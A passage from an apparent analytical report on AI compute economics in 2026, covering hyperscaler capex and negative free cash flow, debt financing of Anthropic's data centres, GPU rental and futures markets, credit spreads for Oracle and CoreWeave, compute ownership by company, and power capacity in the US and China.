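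The forecast was right or slightly late. *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the five companies spent $556.9 billion on capex in the first nine months of 2026 and took in $542.9 billion. A year earlier they had $143.5 billion left over. Capex overtook the money coming in in the second quarter, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026).

| Company | Crossing on Epoch AI's trend | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 |
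|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Already crossed | Negative by July |
| Amazon | Mid-2026 | –$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | Early 2027 | –$9.1 billion |
| Meta | Third quarter of 2027 | –$2.1 billion |
| Microsoft | Third quarter of 2028 | +$18.6 billion |

Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative about three quarters earlier than its trend implied, and Meta's turned negative a year earlier. Alphabet's third-quarter deficit was partly temporary, because the company paid a $5.2 billion European fine and built up a stock of TPUs to sell. Without the fine, the deficit would still have been about $4 billion.

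All five companies remain profitable. They pay for a server upfront but deduct its cost from profits over several years (six at Google), so they can make a profit while their free cash flow is negative. They need savings or outside money to cover the shortfall, and they still have savings. Meta, for example, held more than $82 billion in cash and securities (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*). But *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王馨霖, 2026) reports that S&P Global Ratings expects these five companies and SpaceX to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029.

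### How companies fill the gap

The five companies began by cutting share buybacks. They spent $13.6 billion on them in the first nine months of 2026, down from $81.8 billion a year earlier. That freed $68 billion, but they have little left to cut.

Bonds now provide much more money. The five issued $136 billion of debt in 2025 and nearly $200 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Advisor Perspectives. Companies can also sell new shares, as Alphabet recently did to raise $85 billion, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*.

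A lease lets a company use a data centre that somebody else has paid for. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Meta, for example, has committed to invest 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of projects in Louisiana and Texas and will rent the finished buildings from 2028 and 2029. Other investors will therefore provide about $33 billion that might otherwise have been Meta's capex, and Meta will owe rent instead.

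Capex therefore understates what the companies have promised to pay. At the end of September, Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, plus $152 billion of other obligations and leases that had not started. The total equals more than five years of its capex at the third-quarter rate, though it also covers energy and inventory.

AI developers such as Anthropic can't borrow on these terms by themselves, because they have short financial records. They sign long rental contracts instead, and other companies borrow against the promised rent. Sometimes a supplier that profits from the deal guarantees part of the debt.

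### What lenders accepted from Anthropic

In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion, Anthropic announced a plan to invest $50 billion in American data centres. By August 2026 Epoch AI had traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind that plan, much of it arranged before Anthropic's revenue surged.

Most of the debt pays for chips. A company set up to buy racks of Google's TPUs is borrowing $34.5 billion for them and will lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold, and it must then cover most of what the lenders are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion.

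| Part of the debt | Amount | Interest rate | Lenders' protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | US Treasury yield plus 1 percentage point | Repaid before B, with Broadcom's support |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Repaid before B, with Broadcom's support |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | None beyond Anthropic's rent and the racks |

Lenders charge 2.75 percentage points less for A2 than for B, which saves about $660 million a year on $24 billion. Epoch AI treats the difference as an upper limit on the value of Broadcom's support, because A2 lenders are also repaid first.

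Another $15.2 billion of debt is funding five data centres with 1.43 GW of IT power, or about $10.6 billion per gigawatt. Epoch AI estimates that everything in a data centre except servers and networking costs about $12 billion per gigawatt, so lenders are covering nearly all of that cost. The cloud company Fluidstack will rent the buildings and supply the capacity to Anthropic, and Google will cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. Even with this backing, the debt for one site, Lake Mariner, carries 7.75% interest. Epoch AI thinks lenders want that rate because of possible construction delays and the limits on Google's support.

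Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the leading developers. The case shows that lenders will commit very large sums to a young company, but only 13% of the chip debt had no guarantee. If Broadcom gave the same guarantee on all 20 GW it plans with Apollo and Blackstone, its guarantees would total almost $600 billion, although its exposure to each deal shrinks as the customer pays rent. A collapse in demand for AI would also hurt Broadcom's chip sales just as the guarantees came due.

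### How long the money can last

The Information called capital, rather than compute, the primary bottleneck when it introduced a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. It cited an estimate by Nvidia's Jensen Huang that a gigawatt of data center capacity can cost up to $50 billion, and put the investment needed by 2030 at close to $7 trillion. All three companies rent out AI chips and are much smaller than Google or Microsoft, so money may well be the tightest limit for them even if it isn't for their largest competitors.

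The opposing case is stronger for later years. Epoch AI noted in May that AI capex was approaching $1 trillion a year, which is almost 1% of the world's economic output. Another three years of 70% annual growth would take capex to $4.9 trillion, almost 5% of today's output. Epoch AI's two articles are compatible because one is about the next round of data centres and the other is about what happens if spending keeps multiplying.

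If the trends in capex and cash flow continue, funding could become a serious problem for the five cloud companies roughly two years after their capex catches up with their operating cash flow. Suppose both are $740 billion a year when they cross, which is close to the rate for the first nine months of 2026. If capex then grows 70% a year and cash flow 23%, the companies will need about $350 billion of outside money a year later and $1 trillion the year after that. They were already issuing debt at almost $400 billion a year in early 2026, so the first amount looks manageable. To cover the second, the companies would need far more lenders or a lot more revenue from AI.

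The companies may not try to grow that fast. Fitzgerald expects Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta to spend about $1 trillion in 2027, up 37% from the midpoint of their 2026 guidance, while 王馨霖 cites an industry expectation of $1.3 trillion. Chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so if total spending on AI also grew 37%, purchases of new compute would grow about 1.8-fold, compared with about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A moderate slowdown in spending would slow the growth of compute long before the companies ran out of money.

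So far, late construction has held back Microsoft's spending more than a lack of money has. The company cut its 2026 capex guidance from $175 billion to $170 billion because outside firms were delivering capacity late. Some of those firms could be short of money, but Microsoft wasn't. It sold $25 billion of bonds on 29 October, its first US dollar issue since 2017.

### What rents show about scarcity

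A company that rents a GPU by the hour pays for the chip, the building and the power together. A shortage of any of these, or a rise in demand, can raise the rental price.

Epoch AI reports that chip rents rose about 30% between the start of 2026 and May. Rents for a given amount of compute normally fall, because newer chips do the same work more cheaply. At the usual rate of improvement, they would have fallen about 10% in those months, so by May they were about 45% higher than they would otherwise have been. Epoch AI thinks the most likely cause is purchases by OpenAI and Anthropic.

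More recent prices depend heavily on who measured them. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares two figures for mid-October. An index of actual rentals from neoclouds (specialist companies that rent out AI chips) was $2.74 per GPU-hour, while the median of 36 advertised rates was $3.53. Comparing the first figure with a later advertised rate could show a 29% increase even if neither measure had changed.

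In late November, renting an H100 still cost more than it had a week earlier. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) lists Nvidia's newer B200 at $9.52 per hour and the B300 at $10.85. If a B200 counts as about 2.5 H100e, like the similar chip in a GB200 server, it rented for about $3.80 per H100e-hour. That is well above the October price of an H100, perhaps because the newer chip has more memory and faster connections, which H100e doesn't measure. The comparison is rough because these prices are inferred rather than taken from completed rentals. The weekly gains suggest that compute was still scarce, but they don't show how much rents had risen since May.

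Comparing rents across contract lengths gives a better idea of how long customers expect a shortage to last. Suppose an H100 rents for $2.70 an hour by the month, and its owner expects the rent to fall by a quarter each year. The owner would expect to average about $2.08 over three years, and would probably accept about $2.00 on a three-year contract in return for certainty. Customers willing to pay $2.60 an hour for three years would have to expect the shortage to continue.

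Prepayment is harder to interpret. A large, profitable company that pays a year in advance probably fears that it won't get capacity otherwise. A start-up may have to pay in advance even when chips are plentiful, because the chips' owner doubts that the start-up will stay in business until the contract ends.

The resale value of an old chip depends on the rent it can still earn. Rented at $2.74 an hour for 70% of the year, an H100 earns about $16,800. Over four years, before electricity and other costs, it would earn $46,000 if the rent fell by a quarter each year, or $31,500 if the rent halved each year. A high resale price therefore suggests that buyers expect the shortage to last, which today's rent alone can't show.

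Lenders also have to judge what old chips will be worth. In the Anthropic deal, the lease runs for five years and Google depreciates its servers over six, so most lenders rely on the rent and on Broadcom rather than on resale. The B lenders have more to lose if used racks sell badly, which is one reason they charge 8.5%.

### What Anthropic pays for Colossus 1

Anthropic's deal to rent Colossus 1 from SpaceX offers a rare look at what a leading developer will pay to get compute immediately. The price is up to $15 billion a year, which also covers part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's article on the deal rounds Colossus 1 to 300,000 H100e. If Anthropic were paying for nothing else, the price would be:

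$15 billion ÷ (300,000 × 8,760 hours) ≈ $5.70 per H100e-hour

With the lower count of 280,000 H100e given earlier, the figure would be $6.10 per H100e-hour. By comparison, OpenAI's $16.3 billion cloud bill for 2025 works out at about $1.70 per H100e-hour, if it had an average of 1.1 million H100e available that year.

The true price is lower than $5.70 because Anthropic is also getting part of Colossus 2, and the larger that part is, the lower the price. The table shows how much of Colossus 2 Anthropic would have to be getting for the price to be at various levels, assuming it pays the full $15 billion.

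| Price per H100e-hour | Total compute | Part of Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $5.70 (Colossus 1 alone) | 300,000 H100e | None |
| $3.80 (B200, late November) | 450,000 H100e | 150,000 H100e |
| $2.74 (H100, mid-October) | 625,000 H100e | 325,000 H100e |

SpaceX was planning to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100e, so 325,000 would be less than a quarter of the planned site. The deal may therefore involve no premium, although Epoch AI thinks Anthropic could be paying a large one.

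A premium could still make sense for Anthropic. Its annualised revenue more than tripled in the first quarter, and no new site could have opened in time to meet the added demand. SpaceX also had a reason to rent out the chips, because it needed money for Colossus 2. The price could reflect Anthropic's urgency, SpaceX's need for cash or both.

### Why there are no useful futures prices yet

A futures contract fixes a price today for something settled later. Futures on GPU rents would show how long traders expect scarcity to last, as forward electricity prices do for power. CME, a large American exchange group, planned to launch contracts on H100 and B200 rents on 5 October. Each would cover one month's rent for one GPU, according to 金融界's *两款算力期货，10月5日挂牌* (2026). The data firm Silicon Data would calculate the reference price daily, using data from cloud companies, data centres and private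 rentals.

Campbell reports in *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator, did not approve the contracts by that date. By late October the regulator had received more than 100 responses to a consultation on such products. Srinivasan (2026) reports in *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures* that two other exchanges, Nodal and Architect, were still seeking approval for their contracts in mid-November. So there is no established market whose prices could settle arguments about future scarcity.

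Even after a launch, the market would have to grow very large before AI companies could rely on it. At $2.74 an hour, one monthly H100 contract would be worth about $2,000. The owner of 100,000 H100s would have to sell 1.2 million contracts, worth $2.4 billion, to fix a year's rental income. If only a few thousand contracts traded each day, one large order could move the price sharply.

Futures prices would also reflect both the scarcity of chips and their ageing. If H100 rental for late 2027 traded 25% below today's price, traders might simply expect better chips by then. A similar fall in the B200 contract would be stronger evidence that they expected supply to catch up with demand, because the B200 is newer.

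### Default insurance on Oracle and CoreWeave

A credit default swap (CDS) is insurance against a borrower's default. Its price, called a spread, is quoted in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. At 385 basis points, a lender pays $3.85 a year to insure $100 of debt. A company's bonds also have a spread, which is how much more they yield than safe government debt. When either spread widens, new borrowing usually becomes more expensive.

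Oracle is the clearest example of a large company with strained credit. Its credit default swap spread reached 198 basis points in March and returned to that level in July, according to 赵 in *AI风向标！甲骨文债券CDS升至历史新高*. The spread has nearly doubled since.

The table also estimates the chance of a default within five years by dividing the spread by 60%, the share of their money that lenders conventionally expect to lose in a default. This estimate is too high as a forecast because sellers of default insurance charge for taking the risk as well as for expected losses.

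| Date in 2026 | Oracle's five-year spread (basis points) | Implied chance of default within five years |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | 198 | 15% |
| 14 October | 288 | 21% |
| 25 November | 356 | 26% |
| 4 December | 385 | 27% |

Oracle's bonds due in 2031 yielded 8.47% on 4 December, and S&P rates the company one notch above junk, according to BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*. At that yield, borrowing the full $38 billion cost of a gigawatt would cost $3.2 billion a year in interest, about $1 billion more than at the 5.75% rate on the Broadcom-backed debt. OpenAI paid about $13 billion a year per gigawatt in 2025, so the extra interest would reduce Oracle's profits, but a data centre would still be worth building.

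Losing access to lenders would be more serious. Oracle has about $117 billion of bonds in the main index of US investment-grade debt, and many funds that track such an index can't keep bonds downgraded to junk. 财联社's *AI信贷市场已现“恐慌迹象”？* (2026) reports that in July Morgan Stanley's Lindsay Tyler did not expect a downgrade to junk soon, partly because Oracle could still sell shares and collect prepayments. Oracle's spread has since widened by about 180 basis points.

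CoreWeave is already much closer to that point. In mid-October its spread was above 1,000 basis points and its debt due in 2032 traded at 77 cents on the dollar, according to KSL's *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles*. By the same formula, 1,000 basis points implies a chance of default above 55%.

CoreWeave also began 2026 with about 2.2 GW of contracted power that was not yet active. At $26 billion per gigawatt of IT power, servers and networking for that capacity would cost roughly $40–60 billion, depending on how much of the power goes to cooling. CoreWeave owed nearly $50 billion in October, so it might have to roughly double its debt at a time when existing lenders could sell that debt only at a heavy loss. Customers or chip suppliers could provide some of the money, as they did for Anthropic, but they would probably want something in return.

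### Share prices

A falling share price directly affects construction only when a company needs to sell shares. CoreWeave's shares fell by about a fifth in one day in October, so it would have to sell 25% more shares to raise the same amount. Alphabet's shares fell 12.6% in the week of its third-quarter results, but the company was still worth about $3.5 trillion and could raise another $85 billion by selling shares worth less than 3% of that.

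Share price reactions to quarterly results are also hard to tie to AI spending. Alphabet's shares fell after it reported negative free cash flow, but its advertising revenue had also disappointed and investment losses had reduced its profit. Meta's case is a little clearer, because its shares fell 7% even though its revenue and adjusted earnings beat forecasts. It had raised the bottom of its capex range and declined to give a range for 2027. According to Ehsan, Mark Schilsky of JPMorgan said that investors care "so much more about EPS [earnings per share] than FCF [free cash flow]". If so, share prices may react to heavy spending only once depreciation starts to reduce profits.

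### Telling the explanations apart

Rents can rise because demand is strong or because supply is blocked, and the amount of new compute helps show which. If power shortages had stopped new data centres from opening, rents would have risen while deliveries stalled. In 2026 rents rose while the world's compute grew about 2.6-fold, and third-quarter revenue at the three largest cloud businesses was up 55.7% on a year earlier, according to 中财网's *AI基建狂飙推高资本开支* (2026). Demand therefore explains most of the increase in rents, although faster construction would have kept them lower.

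A wide credit spread can similarly reflect one weak borrower or doubts about the whole industry. Spreads for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia also hit records in October, which suggests a general worry about AI. But they stayed far below Oracle's, and Microsoft could still sell $25 billion of bonds two weeks later. Lenders were mainly distinguishing companies with large profits outside AI from companies that need revenue from AI customers to repay their debts. SpaceX's spread was also at a record by late November (Duprey, 2026, *The Cost of Insuring SpaceX and Oracle Against Default*).

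Comparing Oracle with Amazon doesn't fully isolate Oracle's own weakness, because the same bad news about AI does more damage to a company with more debt. Oracle also relies on OpenAI for about half of its future revenue, according to 财联社, so bad news about OpenAI can raise Oracle's borrowing costs even if nothing changes at its own data centres. On 4 December, Oracle's spread widened by 21 basis points and its shares fell 7.8% after reports that OpenAI had missed its fourth-quarter revenue goal by nearly 20%.

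Rents and spreads can rise together because they cover different periods. A November rent reflects that month's shortage, while a five-year swap covers the years in which Oracle must collect from OpenAI and repay its lenders. If OpenAI stopped paying while rents were still high, Oracle could rent the chips to someone else. But OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Its failure would put many chips back on the market and probably lower rents just when Oracle needed new customers.

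## Which companies hold an advantage that would last

Google has the best claim to a lasting lead in AI compute. At the end of 2025 it owned about a quarter of the world's total, mostly in chips of its own design, and its profitable advertising and cloud businesses help pay for more. OpenAI probably uses as much compute as Google's AI lab, and Anthropic is catching up, but both rent nearly all their compute, often from competitors.

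### Who owns AI compute and who uses it

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips as belonging to the cloud company that provides them, so OpenAI and Anthropic own almost no chips in its figures. It also credits technology companies with some chips they own jointly with outside investors. The table compares these estimates with the compute each company's AI lab uses, in millions of H100e. The ranges are 90% intervals.

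| Company | Owned, end of 2025 (est.) | Used by its lab, end of 2024 (est.) | Used by its lab, end of 2025 (est.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 0.42 | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) |
| Microsoft | Just under 3.5 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Amazon | 2.5 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Meta | 2.3 | 0.25 | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) |
| SpaceX | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) |
| OpenAI | Almost none | 0.39 | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) |
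| Anthropic | Almost none | 0.21 | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) |

The figures for Microsoft and Amazon come from a longform.social summary of Epoch AI's data. SpaceX's 0.55 million covers only chips already running at its two Memphis sites, while the other ownership figures include chips awaiting installation.

Ownership of compute is becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI found that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle held 71% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Meta's share was a little over a tenth. Use is spread more evenly. OpenAI used 10–15% of the compute in operation, and the same method gives 10–13% for Google DeepMind and 7–10% for Anthropic. The ranges for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been the largest user.

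Evidence for 2026 is less complete. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceX's two sites had grown to about 1.4 million H100e by mid-year. By the third quarter, Anthropic was spending on compute at nearly 80% of the rate OpenAI had planned for 2026. In 2025, Anthropic had spent 42% as much as OpenAI.

### Why Google's total overstates what its lab can use

DeepMind used just under a third of the compute that Google owned at the end of 2025. Epoch AI reaches this figure in three steps. Chips awaiting installation reduce the 5.0 million H100e to about 3.4 million in operation. Google's finance chief said that about half of the company's AI compute served its cloud business in 2025. Epoch AI then assumes that DeepMind's models used 35% of the cloud half, mainly to answer business customers, and that DeepMind used 57% of the other half:

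(0.5 × 35%) + (0.5 × 57%) = 46%, and 46% of 3.4 million ≈ 1.6 million H100e

The 35% and 57% are largely educated guesses, and DeepMind's share of the running chips could be from a third to two-thirds. Google uses the rest for cloud customers, ad selection and products such as Search.

Google could move more of these chips to DeepMind, but it would have to break contracts or give up profitable uses. Anthropic alone has promised to pay Google at least $121.3 billion (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). Google is also short of compute itself, and has agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX for $920 million a month from October 2026. If these are Blackwell chips, equivalent to about 280,000 H100s (H100e), Google is paying roughly $4.50 per H100e-hour.

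### Power, chips, money and control

The next table covers the other four tests. Free cash flow is for the third quarter of 2026.

| Company | Power for the next three years | Claims on future chips | Ability to pay | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Total unknown | Shipments of its own TPUs at 2 million H100e a quarter, some for customers (est., Q3 2026) | Free cash flow –$9.1 billion | Owns most |
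| Microsoft | 2.3 GW at one site by May 2028 (est.) | Unknown | Free cash flow +$18.6 billion | Owns most, rents some |
| Amazon | 1.9 GW at one site by March 2028 (est.) | Designs Trainium; future volume unknown | Free cash flow –$33.5 billion | Owns most |
| Meta | 1.7 GW at one site by January 2028 (est.) | Unknown | Free cash flow –$2.1 billion | Owns most, rents some |
| OpenAI | 10 GW contracted in 2026; lease on a 10 GW campus, August 2026 (overlap unknown) | Mostly through suppliers | Annualised revenue above $40 billion, August 2026 | Rents nearly all |
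| Anthropic | Up to 10 GW from Amazon, Google and Broadcom, April 2026 | 5 GW of this is for TPUs | Revenue $17.0 billion, operating loss $0.6 billion, Q3 2026 | Rents nearly all |
| SpaceX | 1.5 GW at one site by February 2027 (est.) | Unknown | S&P expects negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 | Owns nearly all, rents much of it out |

The power column can't be used to rank the companies because it measures different things for different companies. For the owners, it shows the IT power of one large site on Epoch AI's list, while for OpenAI and Anthropic it shows contracts, some of which will take many years to fill. Some capacity may also be counted twice, because Amazon's entry is New Carlisle, which Anthropic uses, and Microsoft will share its largest site with OpenAI.

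Microsoft has the most comfortable finances, but Google can also raise money easily. Its parent, Alphabet, sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes in the third quarter, together more than four times its cash shortfall (Rijo 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Alphabet needs the money because meeting its 2026 plan would take another $63–73 billion of capital spending in the fourth quarter.

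Google is the only company in the table that combines a leading AI lab, a large supply of its own chips and a profitable business outside AI. Microsoft and Amazon also have assets that rivals cannot quickly buy, but much of the benefit goes to OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta is harder to assess, because its claims on future chips are unknown and perhaps half of its compute goes to recommending posts and advertisements.

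### Owning or renting

A company that owns its compute decides who gets it when it is scarce, and doesn't pay for a cloud company's profit margin. At the $13 billion per gigawatt a year that OpenAI paid in 2025, three years of rent would roughly equal the $38 billion cost of building a gigawatt. Rent also covers electricity and staff, which an owner still has to pay for, so it wouldn't save the full rent after that. But a company that expects to need the capacity for five years has good reason to own it, provided the chips stay useful that long.

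Renting lets a company grow before it can pay for its own data centres. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 but had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026).

Companies that rent chips can still bear the risk that the chips become outdated, though. Anthropic's chip leases run for about five years, longer than leading chips usually stay at the frontier, and some of its power agreements last 20 years. A shorter chip lease would leave that risk with the supplier, but it costs more and may not be renewed.

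Owners may also have to give up control of computing capacity to raise cash. Anthropic will pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is delivered, which would cover roughly 940,000 H100e at the price Google is paying. Epoch AI forecasts that SpaceX's two sites will have about 2.1 million H100e early in 2027. That would leave about 40% for SpaceX's own lab, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), after Anthropic's and Google's shares and a small deal with the start-up Reflection AI. SpaceX can take Anthropic's capacity back at short notice, but it would then lose income that helps pay for new data centres.

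### How Anthropic grew through several suppliers

Anthropic is the strongest example in favor of renting compute. By Epoch AI's median estimates, its compute grew 5.7-fold in 2025, compared with 4.5-fold for OpenAI and 3.8-fold for DeepMind. According to Forlini (2026) in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, the company spent years building software that assigns work to Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips. It can therefore use capacity from almost any supplier. When demand surged in early 2026, it took capacity from SpaceX.

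In the third quarter, Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute on short-term contracts, about half its total compute bill, and told investors that this compute cost significantly more than comparable long-term capacity. It spent 58 cents on compute for each dollar of revenue, up from 48 cents in the second quarter, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

Much of this growth could also be reversed. Either side can end the SpaceX agreements on 90 days' notice once initial periods end in January and March 2027, so Anthropic could lose all of that capacity by the end of May. At full delivery, Anthropic's monthly bill from SpaceX will be close to what it spent per month on all its compute in the third quarter. But SpaceX has strong reasons to continue. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic was the unnamed customer that accounted for 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue.

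Anthropic's longer contracts are firmer. It must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft a combined minimum of $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, though Sean notes that payment is due only as they deliver the capacity. All three compete with Anthropic, which warns in its prospectus that they could "prioritize their own compute needs" or learn about its plans from its orders. They also own stakes in Anthropic, so they would lose money if they deprived it of compute. That makes a sudden cut-off unlikely, but Google could still favour DeepMind when Anthropic next asks for more.

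The later years of Anthropic's commitments depend on weaker suppliers. Cape Fear Advisors found that $213.8 billion of the commitments, about 24% of the total, could still be terminated by either party or depended on conditions such as the supplier finding finance. For example, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's agreement with the cloud company Lambda ends if Lambda fails to secure a lease on a building. Only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion is due by September 2027.

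Anthropic has firmer commitments to its suppliers than its customers have to it. Its obligations for the year to September 2027 are $70.7 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). That is slightly more than its annualized third-quarter revenue. Yet Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, many of which can leave with little or no notice. If revenue stopped growing, Anthropic would struggle to keep its position even if every supplier delivered on time.

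Anthropic has begun to seek more control over its computing supply through a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which partners will provide and run dedicated data centres while Anthropic leases the chips. This protects Anthropic from a cloud company that wants its chips back, but it also commits Anthropic to $125.2 billion of rent over five years.

### What OpenAI gained by leaving sites

OpenAI's withdrawals in Texas, Britain and Norway show another benefit of renting. It could abandon planned sites without having to sell buildings or find another use for chips, and it signed for capacity elsewhere. Deutscher (2026) reports in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* that it leased a 10 GW campus from SB Energy in August. Dina (2026) reports in *TensorWave OpenAI deal* that in November it rented 457 MW of AMD chips for six years. These new leases reduce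 OpenAI's flexibility, because a tenant can withdraw this freely only before it signs.

A tenant also has limited power to rescue a late project. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that Oracle's campus there will hold 5.1 million H100e in late 2028, nearly three times the compute OpenAI used at the end of 2025. ServerNews' *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI* (2026) reports that Oracle said in November it had secured all the money for its current round of investment, including funds from its suppliers. But the campus still needs gas, and if that is late, OpenAI can do little except rent elsewhere.

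OpenAI now seems to want some sites of its own. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses* (2026) describes commitments for campuses that OpenAI will own and operate. Ownership would give OpenAI more control over construction, but the company would have to raise the money and deal with local opposition itself.

### Whether designing chips gives a lasting edge

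TPUs made up three-quarters of Google's compute at the end of 2025. Without them, Google would have had about 1.2 million H100e of Nvidia chips, fewer than Meta's 1.8 million.

TPUs are also cheap for Google to use. SemiAnalysis estimates that a TPUv7 costs 44% less per hour to own and run than the chip in Nvidia's GB200 servers, which has a similar peak speed. Google could therefore run about 1.8 TPUs for the cost of one of those chips. Google also pays no cloud margin, and Epoch AI suggests that DeepMind's compute costs less than $1 per H100e-hour. Most of the saving on the chip itself probably comes from avoiding Nvidia's profit margin, so Nvidia could narrow the gap by cutting its prices.

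Rivals cannot quickly copy this advantage. Amazon has used its own Trainium chips at scale, but Trainium2 provides about 750 H100e per megawatt of IT power, compared with roughly 980 for a mix of Nvidia chips and TPUs. Where power is scarce, that lower efficiency may cancel out the savings from a cheaper chip. Meta made few of its own chips in 2025, and OpenAI is still preparing its first with Broadcom.

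Two things limit the advantage Google gets from its TPUs. They need the same scarce wafers, packaging and memory as Nvidia's chips, so a good design does not guarantee a large supply. Google's decision to rent GPUs from SpaceX at several times its own cost is consistent with a shortage, although its cloud customers may have wanted Nvidia chips. Google also supplies TPUs to Anthropic, which brings in revenue and allows larger production runs but gives one of DeepMind's main competitors the same hardware. TPUs are therefore more likely to give Google a lasting advantage as a supplier of compute than to keep DeepMind ahead.

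### Which signals would have identified the gainers

Anthropic gained the most in 2025 and 2026 among the companies that use compute, and SpaceX grew rapidly as an owner of compute. Some public evidence pointed to both developments in advance.

| Signal | What it suggested | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Labs' compute at the end of 2024 | DeepMind and OpenAI would stay well ahead | Anthropic grew fastest, from fourth place to third |
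| Construction at New Carlisle, 2025 | Anthropic would gain | IT power rose from 398 MW in June 2025 to 910 MW in March 2026 |
| Construction at Colossus 2, 2025 | SpaceX's own lab would gain | SpaceX gained compute but rented much of it to rivals |
| Loans for Anthropic's data centres, early 2026 | Anthropic would gain | Its compute bill more than tripled between the first and third quarters |
| OpenAI's withdrawals from sites | OpenAI was retreating | Its contracted capacity kept growing |

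Construction was the best early signal when it was known which company would use the site. Amazon was widely reported to be building New Carlisle for Anthropic, so satellite images of the site were evidence about Anthropic too. Images of Colossus 2 correctly showed it growing fast, but its owner, SpaceXAI, did not use all of it, so the site's size overstated how much compute the company used there.

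The loans are weaker evidence than they look, because Broadcom and Google guaranteed much of the debt. Both are well-informed suppliers, so their willingness to take that risk was probably stronger evidence than the lenders' willingness to accept the guarantees.

Revenue growth would also have been a useful signal. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue tripled in the year to August 2026. Anthropic's grew ninefold in 2025 and surged again in early 2026, and its spending on compute then roughly doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026. In 2025, however, Anthropic's revenue and compute grew together, so revenue was not clearly an early signal that year.

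Investors were right to favor Anthropic over OpenAI in April 2026, but partly for the wrong reason. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that demand for OpenAI's shares had weakened because the company was spending so heavily, while Anthropic had shown discipline. Within six months, Anthropic's compute spending was growing faster than OpenAI's, and the extra compute helped it serve a surge in customers. Its low spending in early 2026 was partly a sign that it had bought too little compute.

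Suppliers' accounts can show a customer's growth before the customer publishes its own, as Cape Fear Advisors argue in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. But the largest arrangements may not appear as separate items, and SpaceX did not name Anthropic even when one customer provided a third of SpaceX's revenue. These accounts are most useful when read with construction records and reports that identify the user.

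All these signals are easier to choose with hindsight, and Anthropic's unusual growth accounts for most of their success. A fairer test would record forecasts for several companies before the results are known. OpenAI would be a good company to include. Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026) reports that OpenAI was discussing revisions to its 2027 capacity expectations in November, after election wins by candidates who favour restrictions on data centres. If the revision is a cut, the sites and contracts involved will matter more than the headline number, because OpenAI has abandoned sites before while its total kept rising.

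## Which countries hold an advantage that would last

The United States has most of the world's AI compute and the best access to new chips, but its data centres often wait years for a grid connection. China adds power stations several times as fast as the United States but can't get enough advanced chips. So far the chip shortage has held China back much more than slow grid connections have held back the United States, and that will probably stay true until at least 2030.

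### How fast each country adds power

The United States added 53 GW of generating capacity in 2025, its largest gain since 2002, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high*. Developers planned another 86 GW for 2026. China's total generating capacity grew by 16.1% in 2025 to 3,890 GW, according to pv magazine's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026). These figures imply a gain of about 540 GW.

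China has since added generating capacity more slowly. Its total reached 4,160 GW at the end of October 2026, according to Xinhua's *截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量达41.6亿千瓦* (2026), up about 270 GW in ten months. The gain in the same months of 2025 was about 400 GW, based on the October 2025 total in Porylo's *China Installed Power Capacity Up 17.3% Y/Y*. China plans to add 1,500 GW between 2026 and 2030, or 300 GW a year, according to Yew and Wen's *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (2026).

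| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Generating capacity added in 2025 | 53 GW | About 540 GW |
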